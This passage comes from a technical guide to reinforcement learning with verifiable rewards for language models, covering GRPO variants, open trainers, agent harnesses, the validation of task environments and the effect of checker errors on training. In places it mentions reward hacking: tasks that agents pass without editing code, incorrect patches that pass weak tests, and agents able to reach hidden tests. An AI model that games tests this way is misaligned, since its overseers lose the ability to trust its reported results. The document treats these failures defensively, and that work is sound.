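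Ratios can be inexact even when the tokens are exact, because the inference server and the trainer usually run the same model with different code, which adds up numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. If the server computes a probability of 0.200 and the trainer computes 0.206, the ratio is 1.03 even though the weights are identical. In May 2026, verl's developers released a tool called vexact to remove this mismatch. It uses the same model definition in the server and the trainer, with low-level routines whose results don't depend on which other requests share the batch.

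Models that route tokens to experts are more sensitive to rounding differences, because a small one can send a token to a different expert and change the token's probability much more than the rounding alone would. With router replay, which verl supports, the trainer reuses the expert choices recorded during generation.

### Fixing GRPO's biases

The remaining problems come from GRPO's formula and would occur even with perfectly fresh data.

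Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward produce no gradient. DAPO, a variant of GRPO published in March 2025, removes these groups, so the trainer has to generate more rollouts to fill the batch. If 60% of groups have identical rewards, filling a batch with 64 useful groups of eight takes about 160 prompts and 1,280 rollouts instead of 512. Filtering keeps the number of useful groups steady across updates, but it doesn't recover the time spent generating the discarded ones.

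The groups that remain also produce biased advantage estimates. Gupta and Joshi cite research showing that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard prompts and overestimates them on easy ones. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time. Any group of eight with mixed results has at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125. A correct rollout therefore scores at most 0.875 above the group mean, but 0.95 above the policy's true average. For a prompt solved 95% of the time, the advantage is overestimated instead. Larger groups reduce the error.

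Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO scored 50 points on AIME 2024, higher than DeepSeek's earlier GRPO result with a model of the same size. But DAPO combined several changes, so the score alone doesn't show how much filtering contributed.

Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over rollouts. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, while each token in a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001. This smaller per-token penalty can make wrong answers longer during training. Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops the division by length. Every token then counts equally, but the longer answer has ten times as much total influence on the update.

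**Standard deviation.** Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to groups in which most rollouts get the same reward. With it, the absolute advantages in a group of eight sum to 5.3 when one rollout succeeds and 8 when four do, so the first group has 66% as much influence as the second. Without it, the sums are 1.75 and 4, and the first group has 44% as much influence. The change also helps with the small format rewards discussed earlier. When all eight answers are wrong and four earn 0.1 for format, the advantages are ±0.05 instead of ±1, so formatting no longer counts as much as correctness.

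**Truncated outputs.** If a rollout reaches the token limit before it gives an answer, the checker has nothing to compare and returns 0. The reasoning may have been fine up to that point, so the penalty adds noise to the reward. A trainer can instead mask such rollouts, leaving them out of the update. According to Gupta and Joshi, masking helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. This may be because a rollout that reaches a long limit is more likely to be stuck in a loop, and masking removes the penalty for looping.

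Trainers can also either include masked rollouts in the group's mean or leave them out. Take a group with two correct answers, two wrong ones and four truncated ones, which are masked. If the truncated answers count as zeros, the correct answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the trainer leaves them out, the advantages are +1 and −1. Two libraries that both offer masking can therefore produce different updates from the same data.

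### The main open trainers

TRL, verl and prime-rl occupy different positions, and two other established trainers, OpenRLHF and NeMo RL, are close to verl in approach:

| Trainer | Maintainer | Scale | How a user adds a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | One GPU up to several machines | Pass a Python function to the trainer |
| verl | The verl project, started by ByteDance's Seed team | Models of up to 671 billion parameters on hundreds of GPUs | Write a scoring function and name it in the configuration |
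| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | Clusters, including large models with experts | Name a verifiers environment in the configuration |
| OpenRLHF | The OpenRLHF project | Clusters | Write a reward function, or an agent class for tasks with several turns |
| NeMo RL | NVIDIA | Clusters, with NVIDIA's Megatron software for large models | Write an environment or connect NeMo Gym |

TRL is the easiest trainer to start with. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which compares it with eight alternatives, rates its infrastructure burden as low because it runs on a single GPU with standard software. For multi-turn tasks, the user supplies a function that creates environments, as Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes. TRL runs the tool calls itself, and the reward function reads each environment's score at the end. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, still alternated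 between generating text and training, but TRL has since added an experimental asynchronous trainer.

verl suits teams that need very large models or want to try many algorithms. It supports GRPO, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, PPO and others, and its contributors include Alibaba's Qwen team, Amazon, NVIDIA and several universities. It can also switch the same GPUs between generation and training without keeping redundant copies of the weights. In return, users have to run more software. Like OpenRLHF and NeMo RL, verl relies on Ray, a system that places programs on a cluster and restarts them if they fail.

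prime-rl does without Ray and coordinates its processes in ordinary Python, which is easier to debug but offers less ready-made help when a machine fails. Its main attraction is the direct connection to the verifiers library. Prime Intellect needed two days and six machines of H200 GPUs for the GLM-4.5-Air run mentioned earlier. In March, Hugging Face described its environment support as tied to Prime Intellect's own hub. That is less true now that the verifiers library can load tasks in other formats.

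Usage is hard to compare. In March 2026, TRL had 3 million downloads a month from the Python Package Index, compared with about 102,000 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. But TRL also covers many methods other than reinforcement learning, and automated systems can download a package many times. On GitHub, where users can star projects they like, verl had 20,200 stars, TRL had 17,800, and prime-rl had 1,200.

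### Training inside unmodified coding agents

In TRL's standard interface, the trainer runs the loop of model calls and tool calls, but a coding agent already has its own loop. The verifiers library avoids this conflict with its interception server. In 2026, other open projects adopted the same idea using a capture proxy, a small program that sits between the agent and the model.

Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* describes how TRL trains a coding agent called pi. The agent runs in an OpenEnv session and sends its requests to a proxy as if it were an ordinary model API. The proxy forwards them to the inference server and records the token IDs and log probabilities of each reply. When the agent stops, TRL rebuilds the training data from these records, and a verifier hidden from the agent scores the files the agent left behind. TRL assigns the whole rollout's advantage to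 every token selected for training. New weights go to the inference server during training, so the agent keeps using the current policy.

In the example, the agent solves competitive programming problems by writing a file called `solution.py`. The reward is the share of hidden tests that the file passes. The example needs only two GPUs, one for generation and one for training.

The user still has to write a short function that picks out the agent's real turns, because agents also call the model for side jobs, such as giving a session a title. If those calls stayed in the data, the reward for a successful bug fix would also reinforce whatever title the policy had chosen. The example also runs the agent as a local process, which is convenient for a first test but may let the agent reach other files on the machine. A serious run would need stronger isolation to keep the tests hidden.

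*The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, an open project from FineEnvs hosted on Hugging Face, extended the approach to many agents in October 2026. It presents a way to train open models inside real harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. The agent programs stay the same, but they call the open model being trained instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The pi example handles only the Chat Completions format, so supporting Claude Code and Codex also means handling the formats they require. *Agent Lightning* (Zhiyuan He and Yuqing Yang, 2026) describes a similar framework from Microsoft. Version 1.0, also from October, has about 3,500 lines of code and connects existing agents to a trainer so that developers don't have to rebuild them.

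Training in several harnesses should make a model less dependent on one program's tool names and message formats. Liquid AI does this in the last training stage of its small language model LFM2.5-2.6B, drawing a task and then picking a suitable harness at random. With GRPO, it makes sense to use the same harness for all rollouts in a group. If four rollouts succeed in an easy harness and four fail in a difficult one, the advantages reflect the choice of harness, and training reinforces everything the policy did in the easy one.

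## How open tasks are shared and validated

TRL, verl and prime-rl are free to download, and switching from GRPO to DAPO usually means changing a few settings. Creating a good task takes far more work, because the author has to find a problem that the policy solves some of the time, install the software it depends on, and write a check that correctly grades solutions the author didn't anticipate.

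Training also uses many tasks. In the earlier DAPO example, filling one batch took about 160 prompts, so a run of 1,000 steps would need about 160,000. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the run would repeat each one about 320 times. Long before that, the policy would solve many of them on every attempt and stop learning from them.

Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, compares building environments with the human data labelling that earlier models depended on. Prime Intellect sells tools for this work, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

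### Environments as installable packages

Environments used to be hard to reuse because their code was usually tied to one trainer. *Exploring Environments Hub* describes its author's earlier project to train a model to schedule events, which ended up as a full code repository even though the task involved only a single reply. On 27 August 2025, Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a website where anyone can publish an environment. Prime Intellect's *Environments Hub* (2025) says the company did so because startups were building environments to sell exclusively to a few large labs, and because open models would fall behind if the good environments stayed closed.

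Each environment on the Hub is a versioned Python package, which one command installs:

```
prime env install primeintellect/alphabet-sort@0.1.5
```

The package contains the data, the reward function and the code that generates prompts. The Hub also shows how various models score, though sometimes on very few examples. In September 2025, its result for GPT-4.1-mini on alphabet-sort came from five prompts with three rollouts each. In the walkthrough, a small model's average reward on five prompts rose from 0.403 to 0.578 after training on the same task, but the improvement was clear only after testing on more prompts.

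The Hub grew quickly, partly because Prime Intellect paid contributors. *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (Prime Intellect, 2025) offered $100 to $500 for simple environments and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for complex ones. Anyone who rebuilt an established benchmark for one of the larger bounties had to reproduce its known scores for several models. This is a good test of whether the copy matches the original, but it doesn't catch any mistakes copied from the original.

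By October 2025, the programme had produced more than 400 environments, and Prime Intellect had reviewed just over 80. They included theorem proving, browser automation, legal and financial tasks, and games such as Wordle. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reported more than 2,500 community environments in November 2026.

### Harbor's folder format

A Python package still depends on the library it was written for. Harbor, which the developers of Terminal-Bench released in November 2025, instead defines a task as a folder of ordinary files:

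```
instruction.md            what the agent should do
task.toml                 time limits, memory and other settings
environment/Dockerfile    how to build the container
solution/solve.sh         a reference solution (optional)
tests/test.sh             the check
```

The test script has to write a number to a file called `reward.txt`. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, this often takes only a few lines, which run the tests and then write 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

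In Terminal-Bench's earlier format, a parser in the benchmark's own code converted the test output into a result, so the task couldn't produce a reward by itself. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* also says that task authors sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the container image. Harbor keeps the files for the image in a separate folder and copies the tests into the container at run time. A Harbor task does its own scoring, so other libraries can run it without installing Harbor.

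Since March 2026, authors have been able to publish Harbor tasks in a public registry themselves. Since April, they have also been able to split a long task into steps, each with its own instruction and tests.

### OpenEnv's move to a foundation

OpenEnv began in October 2025 as a joint project of Meta and Hugging Face. A committee of nine organisations, including NVIDIA and Prime Intellect, began overseeing it in June 2026. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) also narrowed the project's purpose to standardising how developers publish and run environments, leaving other libraries to define rewards.

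On 22 October 2026, Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) describes its governance as vendor-neutral, with no single company in control. This gives users some protection if one company loses interest or wants to change the interface for its own benefit, but it doesn't show whether a given environment works. In June, Hugging Face planned an automatic check of environments' quality and of how much they help a model learn. Its *OpenEnv documentation* still described the project as experimental in August.

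### Where tasks come from

Many programming tasks are built from real pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a software project. A pull request that fixes a bug often includes new tests. To turn it into a task, the task's creator gives the agent the code from before the fix and a description of the problem. The tests then check the agent's solution, with the original fix kept as the reference solution.

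SWE-rebench V2, from the cloud company Nebius, continuously mines new pull requests for tasks. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* counts 32,079 of its tasks in 20 programming languages. Scoring them takes about 3,600 lines of code just to read the test results, because each language's tools print them differently. A model can't have memorised the fix for a recent task if its training data ended before the fix appeared, but this advantage disappears as newer models come out.

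A second method is to plant bugs in working code. SWE-smith, from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, plants bugs and keeps the tests that catch each one. This produced 88,130 tasks in eight languages. One repository can supply many tasks, so the slow work of getting its software to run happens only once. But planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make, and undoing one small edit may be easier than fixing a flaw in the design.

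Puzzles don't need an existing project, since a program can generate them together with their checker. Reasoning Gym contains around 100 kinds of reasoning task, each with a hand-written program that can produce as many instances as a trainer needs. Adding another kind means writing more code by hand, whereas ReSyn uses a language model to write the code.

### How ReSyn generates and tests puzzles

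He and colleagues started with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation". For each keyword, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments in Python. Each has one function that generates random instances at a chosen difficulty, one that turns an instance into a question, and one that checks the reply. About half of the roughly 800 environments survived two filters:

1. The same model reviewed the code and sample questions. The checker had to work without a stored answer, or the problem had to be easy for a program but hard to solve by hand. The questions also had to be complete and free of shortcuts. The model could revise an environment that failed, and it was discarded if it failed again.
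2. The model attempted questions at five levels of difficulty. He and colleagues kept an environment only if the success rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose.

The second filter removes puzzles that are trivial or impossible. It should also catch a checker that accepts or rejects every answer, but it will probably miss one that makes only occasional mistakes.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps on 16,000 instances:

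| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), 23 kinds of reasoning task | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The gain on BBH probably overstates how well the training generalises. Some of the keywords came from showing Claude one problem from each BBH task, so the training puzzles are similar to those tasks. The gain also shrinks to 2.8 points when the prompt includes three worked examples. On BBH's harder successor, always giving the most common answer would score 13.1%, only slightly less than the trained model. The mathematics tests are less similar to the training puzzles, but the AIME gain is only about one more problem out of 30.

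He and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the total number of instances at about 16,000:

| Environments | Instances of each | BBH score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |

The algorithm and the amount of data stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that a shortage of varied tasks can limit training. But 25 environments did better than 100, so some of the difference may depend on which environments each set included.

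Another comparison varied the source of the reward. The policy scored 75.2% on BBH when the model wrote checkers, 74.9% when the model wrote code to compute an answer key, and 68.8% when the model worked out the key in prose. Running code therefore mattered much more than whether the code checked a reply or solved the problem.

### A collection of 365,000 tasks

In July 2026, Prime Intellect put 23 existing tasksets behind the interface of verifiers v1:

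| Domain | Tasksets | Tasks | Largest taskset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | about 198,000 | SWE-smith, 83,519 |
| Terminal | 4 | about 28,600 | TMax, 14,600 |
| Search | 8 | about 137,600 | PaperSearchQA, 59,907 |

Each taskset keeps its original scoring method, and the shared interface handles everything else, including hiding the grading material from the agent until the agent has finished. Prime Intellect also hosts about 135,000 ready-made container images, because a thousand simultaneous rollouts downloading from Docker Hub, the usual public source, would quickly hit its rate limits.

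Not all of the roughly 365,000 tasks are suitable for training. The total includes all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, although the taskset loads only 6,275 by default. About 6,000 tasks belong to benchmarks, which developers normally keep for testing. For about 90,000 of the search tasks, an LLM judge compares the reply with a reference answer, so their rewards have the weaknesses of LLM judges.

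### Validation step by step

A programming task can give a useful reward only if its tests fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. Prime Intellect checks both without using a model:

1. **No edit.** It sets up the repository and runs the tests without changing the code. If they pass, an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing, so the task is dropped.
2. **Reference fix.** It applies the original fix in a fresh container and runs the tests again. If they fail, the image may be broken, or the expected output may have changed since the author wrote the task.
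3. **Repeats.** It retries failures up to ten times and runs some datasets through a second, independent pass. This exposes flaky tests, whose result changes between runs of the same code, often because they depend on timing or a network connection.
4. **Debugging.** Developers run commands in the task's container to find out whether the task or its set-up is at fault.
5. **Publication.** Prime Intellect uploads the surviving tasks along with a record of the exclusions, so others can audit them.

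The verifiers library has a `validate` command that runs the first two checks on any taskset that supports them.

Whether repeated runs filter out tasks with flaky tests depends on how the results are counted as well as on the number of runs. Suppose a correct fix passes a flaky test 80% of the time. If a single failure is enough to reject the task, the probability of catching the problem is 20% with one run, 36% with two, and 89% with ten. If a single success is enough to keep the task, more runs increase the chance of keeping it.

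The share of tasks that survived varied widely:

| Taskset | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego, tasks from real issues | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Together, these datasets lost almost half of their tasks. The percentages aren't a fair ranking of quality, because the datasets went through different checks. For SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect dropped tasks with flaky results and removed entire languages whose images were broken, which may have discarded some working tasks. Multi-SWE tasks had to pass a no-edit check and pass the reference-fix check twice. Some tasks may also have worked on their authors' machines but not in Prime Intellect's containers. The two datasets with the largest losses both cover many languages, so their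 builders had to get many sets of tools working.

### Training on unvalidated tasks

The effect on training depends on how a task is broken. If no solution can pass the tests, every rollout in the group fails and the group provides no training signal. If all the tasks removed from Multi-SWE had this flaw, more than half the rollouts on the original dataset would be wasted, with or without DAPO's filter.

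Tasks that agents can pass without editing the code can do more harm. Suppose seven agents leave the code almost unchanged and pass, while the eighth attempts a real repair and breaks something. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, so training discourages attempts at repair.

Flaky tasks are harder to spot from the rewards. If a policy always finds the right fix but the test passes only half the time, the group has a mix of successes and failures. These rewards look the same as those from a task of medium difficulty, which is ideal for GRPO, so any filter that selects for medium difficulty will keep the flaky task. Choosing tasks by success rate can therefore increase the share of flaky ones in training.

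Broken tasks also distort measurements of progress. If 15% of a dataset's tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect policy averages a reward of only 0.85. A developer who doesn't know this might blame the model or the algorithm when the reward stops rising.

### Problems that validation can't detect

The two checks test only the original code and the reference fix, but an agent may write something different from both. Tests inherited from a pull request can reject a correct fix that works in another way, and validation can't detect this because the reference fix always passes the tests written for it. Validation also doesn't show whether the tests would catch a wrong fix.

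Validating a task by running a reference solution doesn't test the instruction either, because the result is the same however vague the instruction is. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling tasks, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40% when they described the calendars in ordinary language. Working out which calendar is meant may be a fair part of the job, but the task is unfair if the description is too vague to identify the right one. For SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI used human reviewers to select 500 tasks that could fairly be solved.

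A validated task can still be too easy or too hard to learn from, and the only way to find out is to have a model attempt it. Harbor Index is a benchmark with much stricter selection. According to Harbor, its developers used repeated model runs, automatic searches for broken tasks, human audits and checks for reward hacking to choose 82 tasks from more than 6,000. That is enough tasks for a benchmark but too few for a training set.

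"Validated" also covers checks of different strength. Prime Intellect reports that all 14,600 TMax containers started and completed their set-up. This rules out broken images but doesn't show that a correct solution earns the reward. Validation of other tasksets in the collection was still pending in July.

### Duplicates, benchmark overlap and licences

Combining datasets can introduce duplicates. WideSeek, one of the search tasksets, has three overlapping parts of 20,000 questions each but only 44,632 distinct questions, so about a quarter of the rows are repeats. Datasets mined from GitHub may contain the same pull request under different names. Duplicates give some tasks extra weight, and if one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test score is too high.

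Exact copies are easy to find by comparing repositories and commits, but near-duplicates are harder to detect. For example, ReSyn's keywords include both "topological sort" and "topological sorting", which could easily lead to the same puzzle. To find such duplicates, He et al. had a model describe each task and measured how similar the descriptions were. Two descriptions with a similarity above about 0.8 usually referred to the same underlying task.

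The collection offers training sets and benchmarks through the same interface, so one wrong name in a configuration file can lead someone to train on a benchmark by accident. Training and test data can also overlap less obviously, when two datasets draw on the same repository. Scale-SWE and SWE-Bench Verified both contain Python tasks, so anyone who trains on one and tests on the other should check for shared projects. If there are any, the model may do well partly because it is already familiar with those projects.

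Users need to check whether each dataset's licences allow what they plan to do. A single task can contain a project's code, a user's description of a bug and the dataset builder's own tests, and the verifiers library's MIT licence covers none of these. Prime Intellect keeps the original licences on its cleaned copies and links to the sources, so users of those copies still need to check the terms themselves.

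### Who pays for upkeep

Tasks can stop working even if nobody changes them. A package may disappear from its server, or a website may change its content. BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, avoids the problem of changing websites by having agents search a fixed set of 100,195 documents instead of the live web. Meridian Labs, whose software runs Harbor datasets in the evaluation framework Inspect, lets users pin an exact version of each dataset. It also keeps a list of datasets that currently don't run.

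Much of the money goes into making new environments. Prime Intellect pays its bounties when a contributor finishes an environment, so the contributor has little financial reason to repair it a year later. The company maintains its own 23 integrations and uses them in its research. It raised $130 million in a funding round, so it can afford this for now. Free environments also attract customers for its computing services, but if that business changed, users could lose the image registry that many of the tasks rely on.

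The Farama Foundation, which maintains environments for older kinds of reinforcement learning, had already warned that maintenance stops when a key person quits or a company fails. Copying the project and continuing separately isn't a good solution, because researchers need to use the same version to compare results. Farama's solution was a neutral non-profit organisation, and a similar one now hosts OpenEnv. That organisation looks after OpenEnv's interface, but someone still has to repair the individual environments.

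Terminal-Bench 3.0's developers say they treat the benchmark as software that needs continuous maintenance. They test tasks automatically when the tasks change, number versions by how much has changed, and carry earlier results over to new versions.

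## How often checkers err and what the errors do to training

A task can run without trouble even when its checker gives wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their frequency. Random errors mostly slow training, whereas errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it.

### Answer matching mostly rejects correct answers

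On mathematics, rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the source of Gupta and Joshi's main figures, reports that at least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but that they accepted on average only 86% to 93% of all correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

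Xu and colleagues (2025), who built TinyV, examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This is the share of rejections that were wrong. The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected, so it also depends on how many correct responses the checker accepts. If a checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the 400 it rejects are also correct, it has rejected 154 of 754 correct responses, or 20%. If it accepts only 200, all of them correct, and 38.5% of its rejections are still wrong, it has rejected 308 of 508, or 61%.

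*Where the Verifier Fails* measures false negatives without needing people to label any responses. Its author, Esther Xin, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is an error. Xin tested four configurations:

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
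| String, numeric and SymPy checks in turn | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX configuration, so most of its errors should be easy to fix. The SymPy checker never rejected a rewrite, but it crashed on 12.7% of them. If the reward function scores a crash as zero, the policy loses as much reward as it would from a rejection.

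Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the table doesn't rank the checkers by quality. Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so the failure rate on real outputs could be much lower or higher.

### Unit tests err in both directions

Gaps in the tests let many wrong programs through. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. In 8.82% of rollouts, the original tests rewarded a program that a stricter set would have rejected. Close to half of those programs were actually wrong, and the stricter tests had rejected the rest by mistake.

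For larger software tasks, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan (2026), who had an automated attacker search for incorrect patches that pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-Bench Verified and for at least 25.0% of those in R2E-Gym. These figures count tasks with a gap in their tests, which ordinary attempts may rarely hit. But Prime Intellect's validation kept 99% of R2E-Gym's tasks, so passing it is weak evidence that a task's tests reject incorrect patches.

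Tests taken from a merged change can also reject a correct fix that works differently from the original. Suppose a program crashes when it opens an empty file. The developer makes it report "file is empty" instead, and the new test checks for those words. If an agent stops the crash but makes the program report "no data found", it fails the test even though it fixed the bug and the bug report never specified a message. Prime Intellect lists error messages, the names of private helper functions and the exact shape of a returned value as typical causes of such rejections.

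If eight agents all stop the crash and two happen to use the expected words, "file is empty", those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training then makes the policy more likely to write that phrase, which is useless on other tasks. Prime Intellect calls such near misses "pure noise in the training signal". That seems to slightly understate the problem, because the same wording fails every time, and a policy that sees the task often enough could memorise the expected wording.

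Having a model write new tests doesn't reliably help. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### Judges mostly accept wrong answers

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) compared two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the LLM judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. An LLM judge makes more sense where rule-based checking fails badly, as in general science.

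Some learned verifiers are more likely to reject a correct response than to accept a wrong one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) used a threshold to turn the scores of several reward models into yes-or-no verdicts. One of them, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Lowering the threshold would presumably make it reject fewer correct responses but accept more wrong ones.

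A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (2026), Zhou and colleagues tested a judge that had no reference answer. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They didn't train a policy against the judge, but a judge used in training could plausibly miss a larger share of wrong answers as the policy improves.

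### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong response with probability p and rejects a correct one with probability n, whatever the response contains. Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response then earns p on average and a correct one earns 1 − n. One formula covers both cases:

average reward = p + (1 − p − n) × r

Averaging over a group gives the same expression with mean(r) in place of r. When the trainer subtracts the group mean, the p cancels:

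average reward − group mean = J × (r − mean(r)), where J = 1 − p − n

So the errors multiply the learning signal by J, which statisticians call Youden's index. Take p = 0.05 and n = 0.15, which makes J = 0.80, and a group of eight with two correct rollouts:

| | Perfect checker | p = 0.05, n = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward if correct | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average reward if wrong | 0 | 0.05 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
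| Correct minus mean | +0.75 | +0.60 |
| Wrong minus mean | −0.25 | −0.20 |

Both differences are 80% of what they would be with a perfect checker. The group mean happens to be the same in both columns because the two kinds of error cancel out, so a developer watching the average reward would see nothing unusual.

At J = 0, the reward does not distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. This is true of a checker that accepts or rejects at random with equal odds (p = n = 0.5), and also of one with p = 0.3 and n = 0.7, which accepts 30% of responses whether they are correct or not. The weights still change after each batch, but only by chance. If J is negative, wrong responses receive higher rewards on average than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

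By this measure, the rule-based checker on MATH-500 has a J of 0.90 and the LLM judge 0.50. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rate or Fate?* that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. In their mathematical model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker.

### Where the derivation stops holding

The formula is exact when the trainer only subtracts the mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. In the example above, this makes no difference when the policy solves a quarter of its attempts. When it solves 95%, the expected signal in groups of eight falls to about 69% of the clean signal instead of 80%, because false rejections increase the spread of rewards that would otherwise be nearly all the same.

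A penalty for drifting from the starting model also changes the final result. Rad and colleagues show that training with one settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the reward relative to the penalty, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. *Noise-corrected GRPO* used such a penalty and trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, without clipping. Random reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

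The most important assumption is that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random, and calls errors systematic if they depend on the question or on what the response contains, such as a keyword or a format. Training can change how often systematic errors occur, and therefore p and n, so a J measured at the start may soon be out of date. Most of the real errors above are systematic, such as when a checker rejects a trailing full stop every time.

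### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts of the tests. They ran each setting five times without a drift penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt:

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
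| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes close to J = 0, as predicted. But the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps, so it's unclear whether noise changes only the speed of learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tried to close the gap by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with extra rollouts per prompt, but the gap in accuracy persisted. More rollouts aren't the same as more steps, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that a noisy checker will lower the accuracy a developer can reach on a fixed budget.

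The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, and false positives did more damage. Dividing by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. For a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the average advantage of a correct rollout in a group of eight exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.75 when the checker makes only false negatives, and by about 0.60 when it makes only false positives.

The best-known evidence that training tolerates errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO and flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that correct answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), the model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Training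 failed when 50% of questions were flipped.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the same model reached 70.21% when Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require correct verdicts. The same puzzle arises with random rewards. Tolerance of wrong verdicts also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when verdicts were flipped on 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4). That model did poorly even with clean rewards.

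### Flipping a group or a single rollout

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared two ways of adding the same amount of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, where the reward is the share of tests passed. One method, flipping the results for whole groups, had little effect at rates up to 20%, with average reward late in training staying within one point of the noise-free run's 0.890. The reward was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The validation set has only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

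Flipping individual rollouts did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best validation reward was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips, compared with 0.900 without noise. Only two runs used individual flips, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

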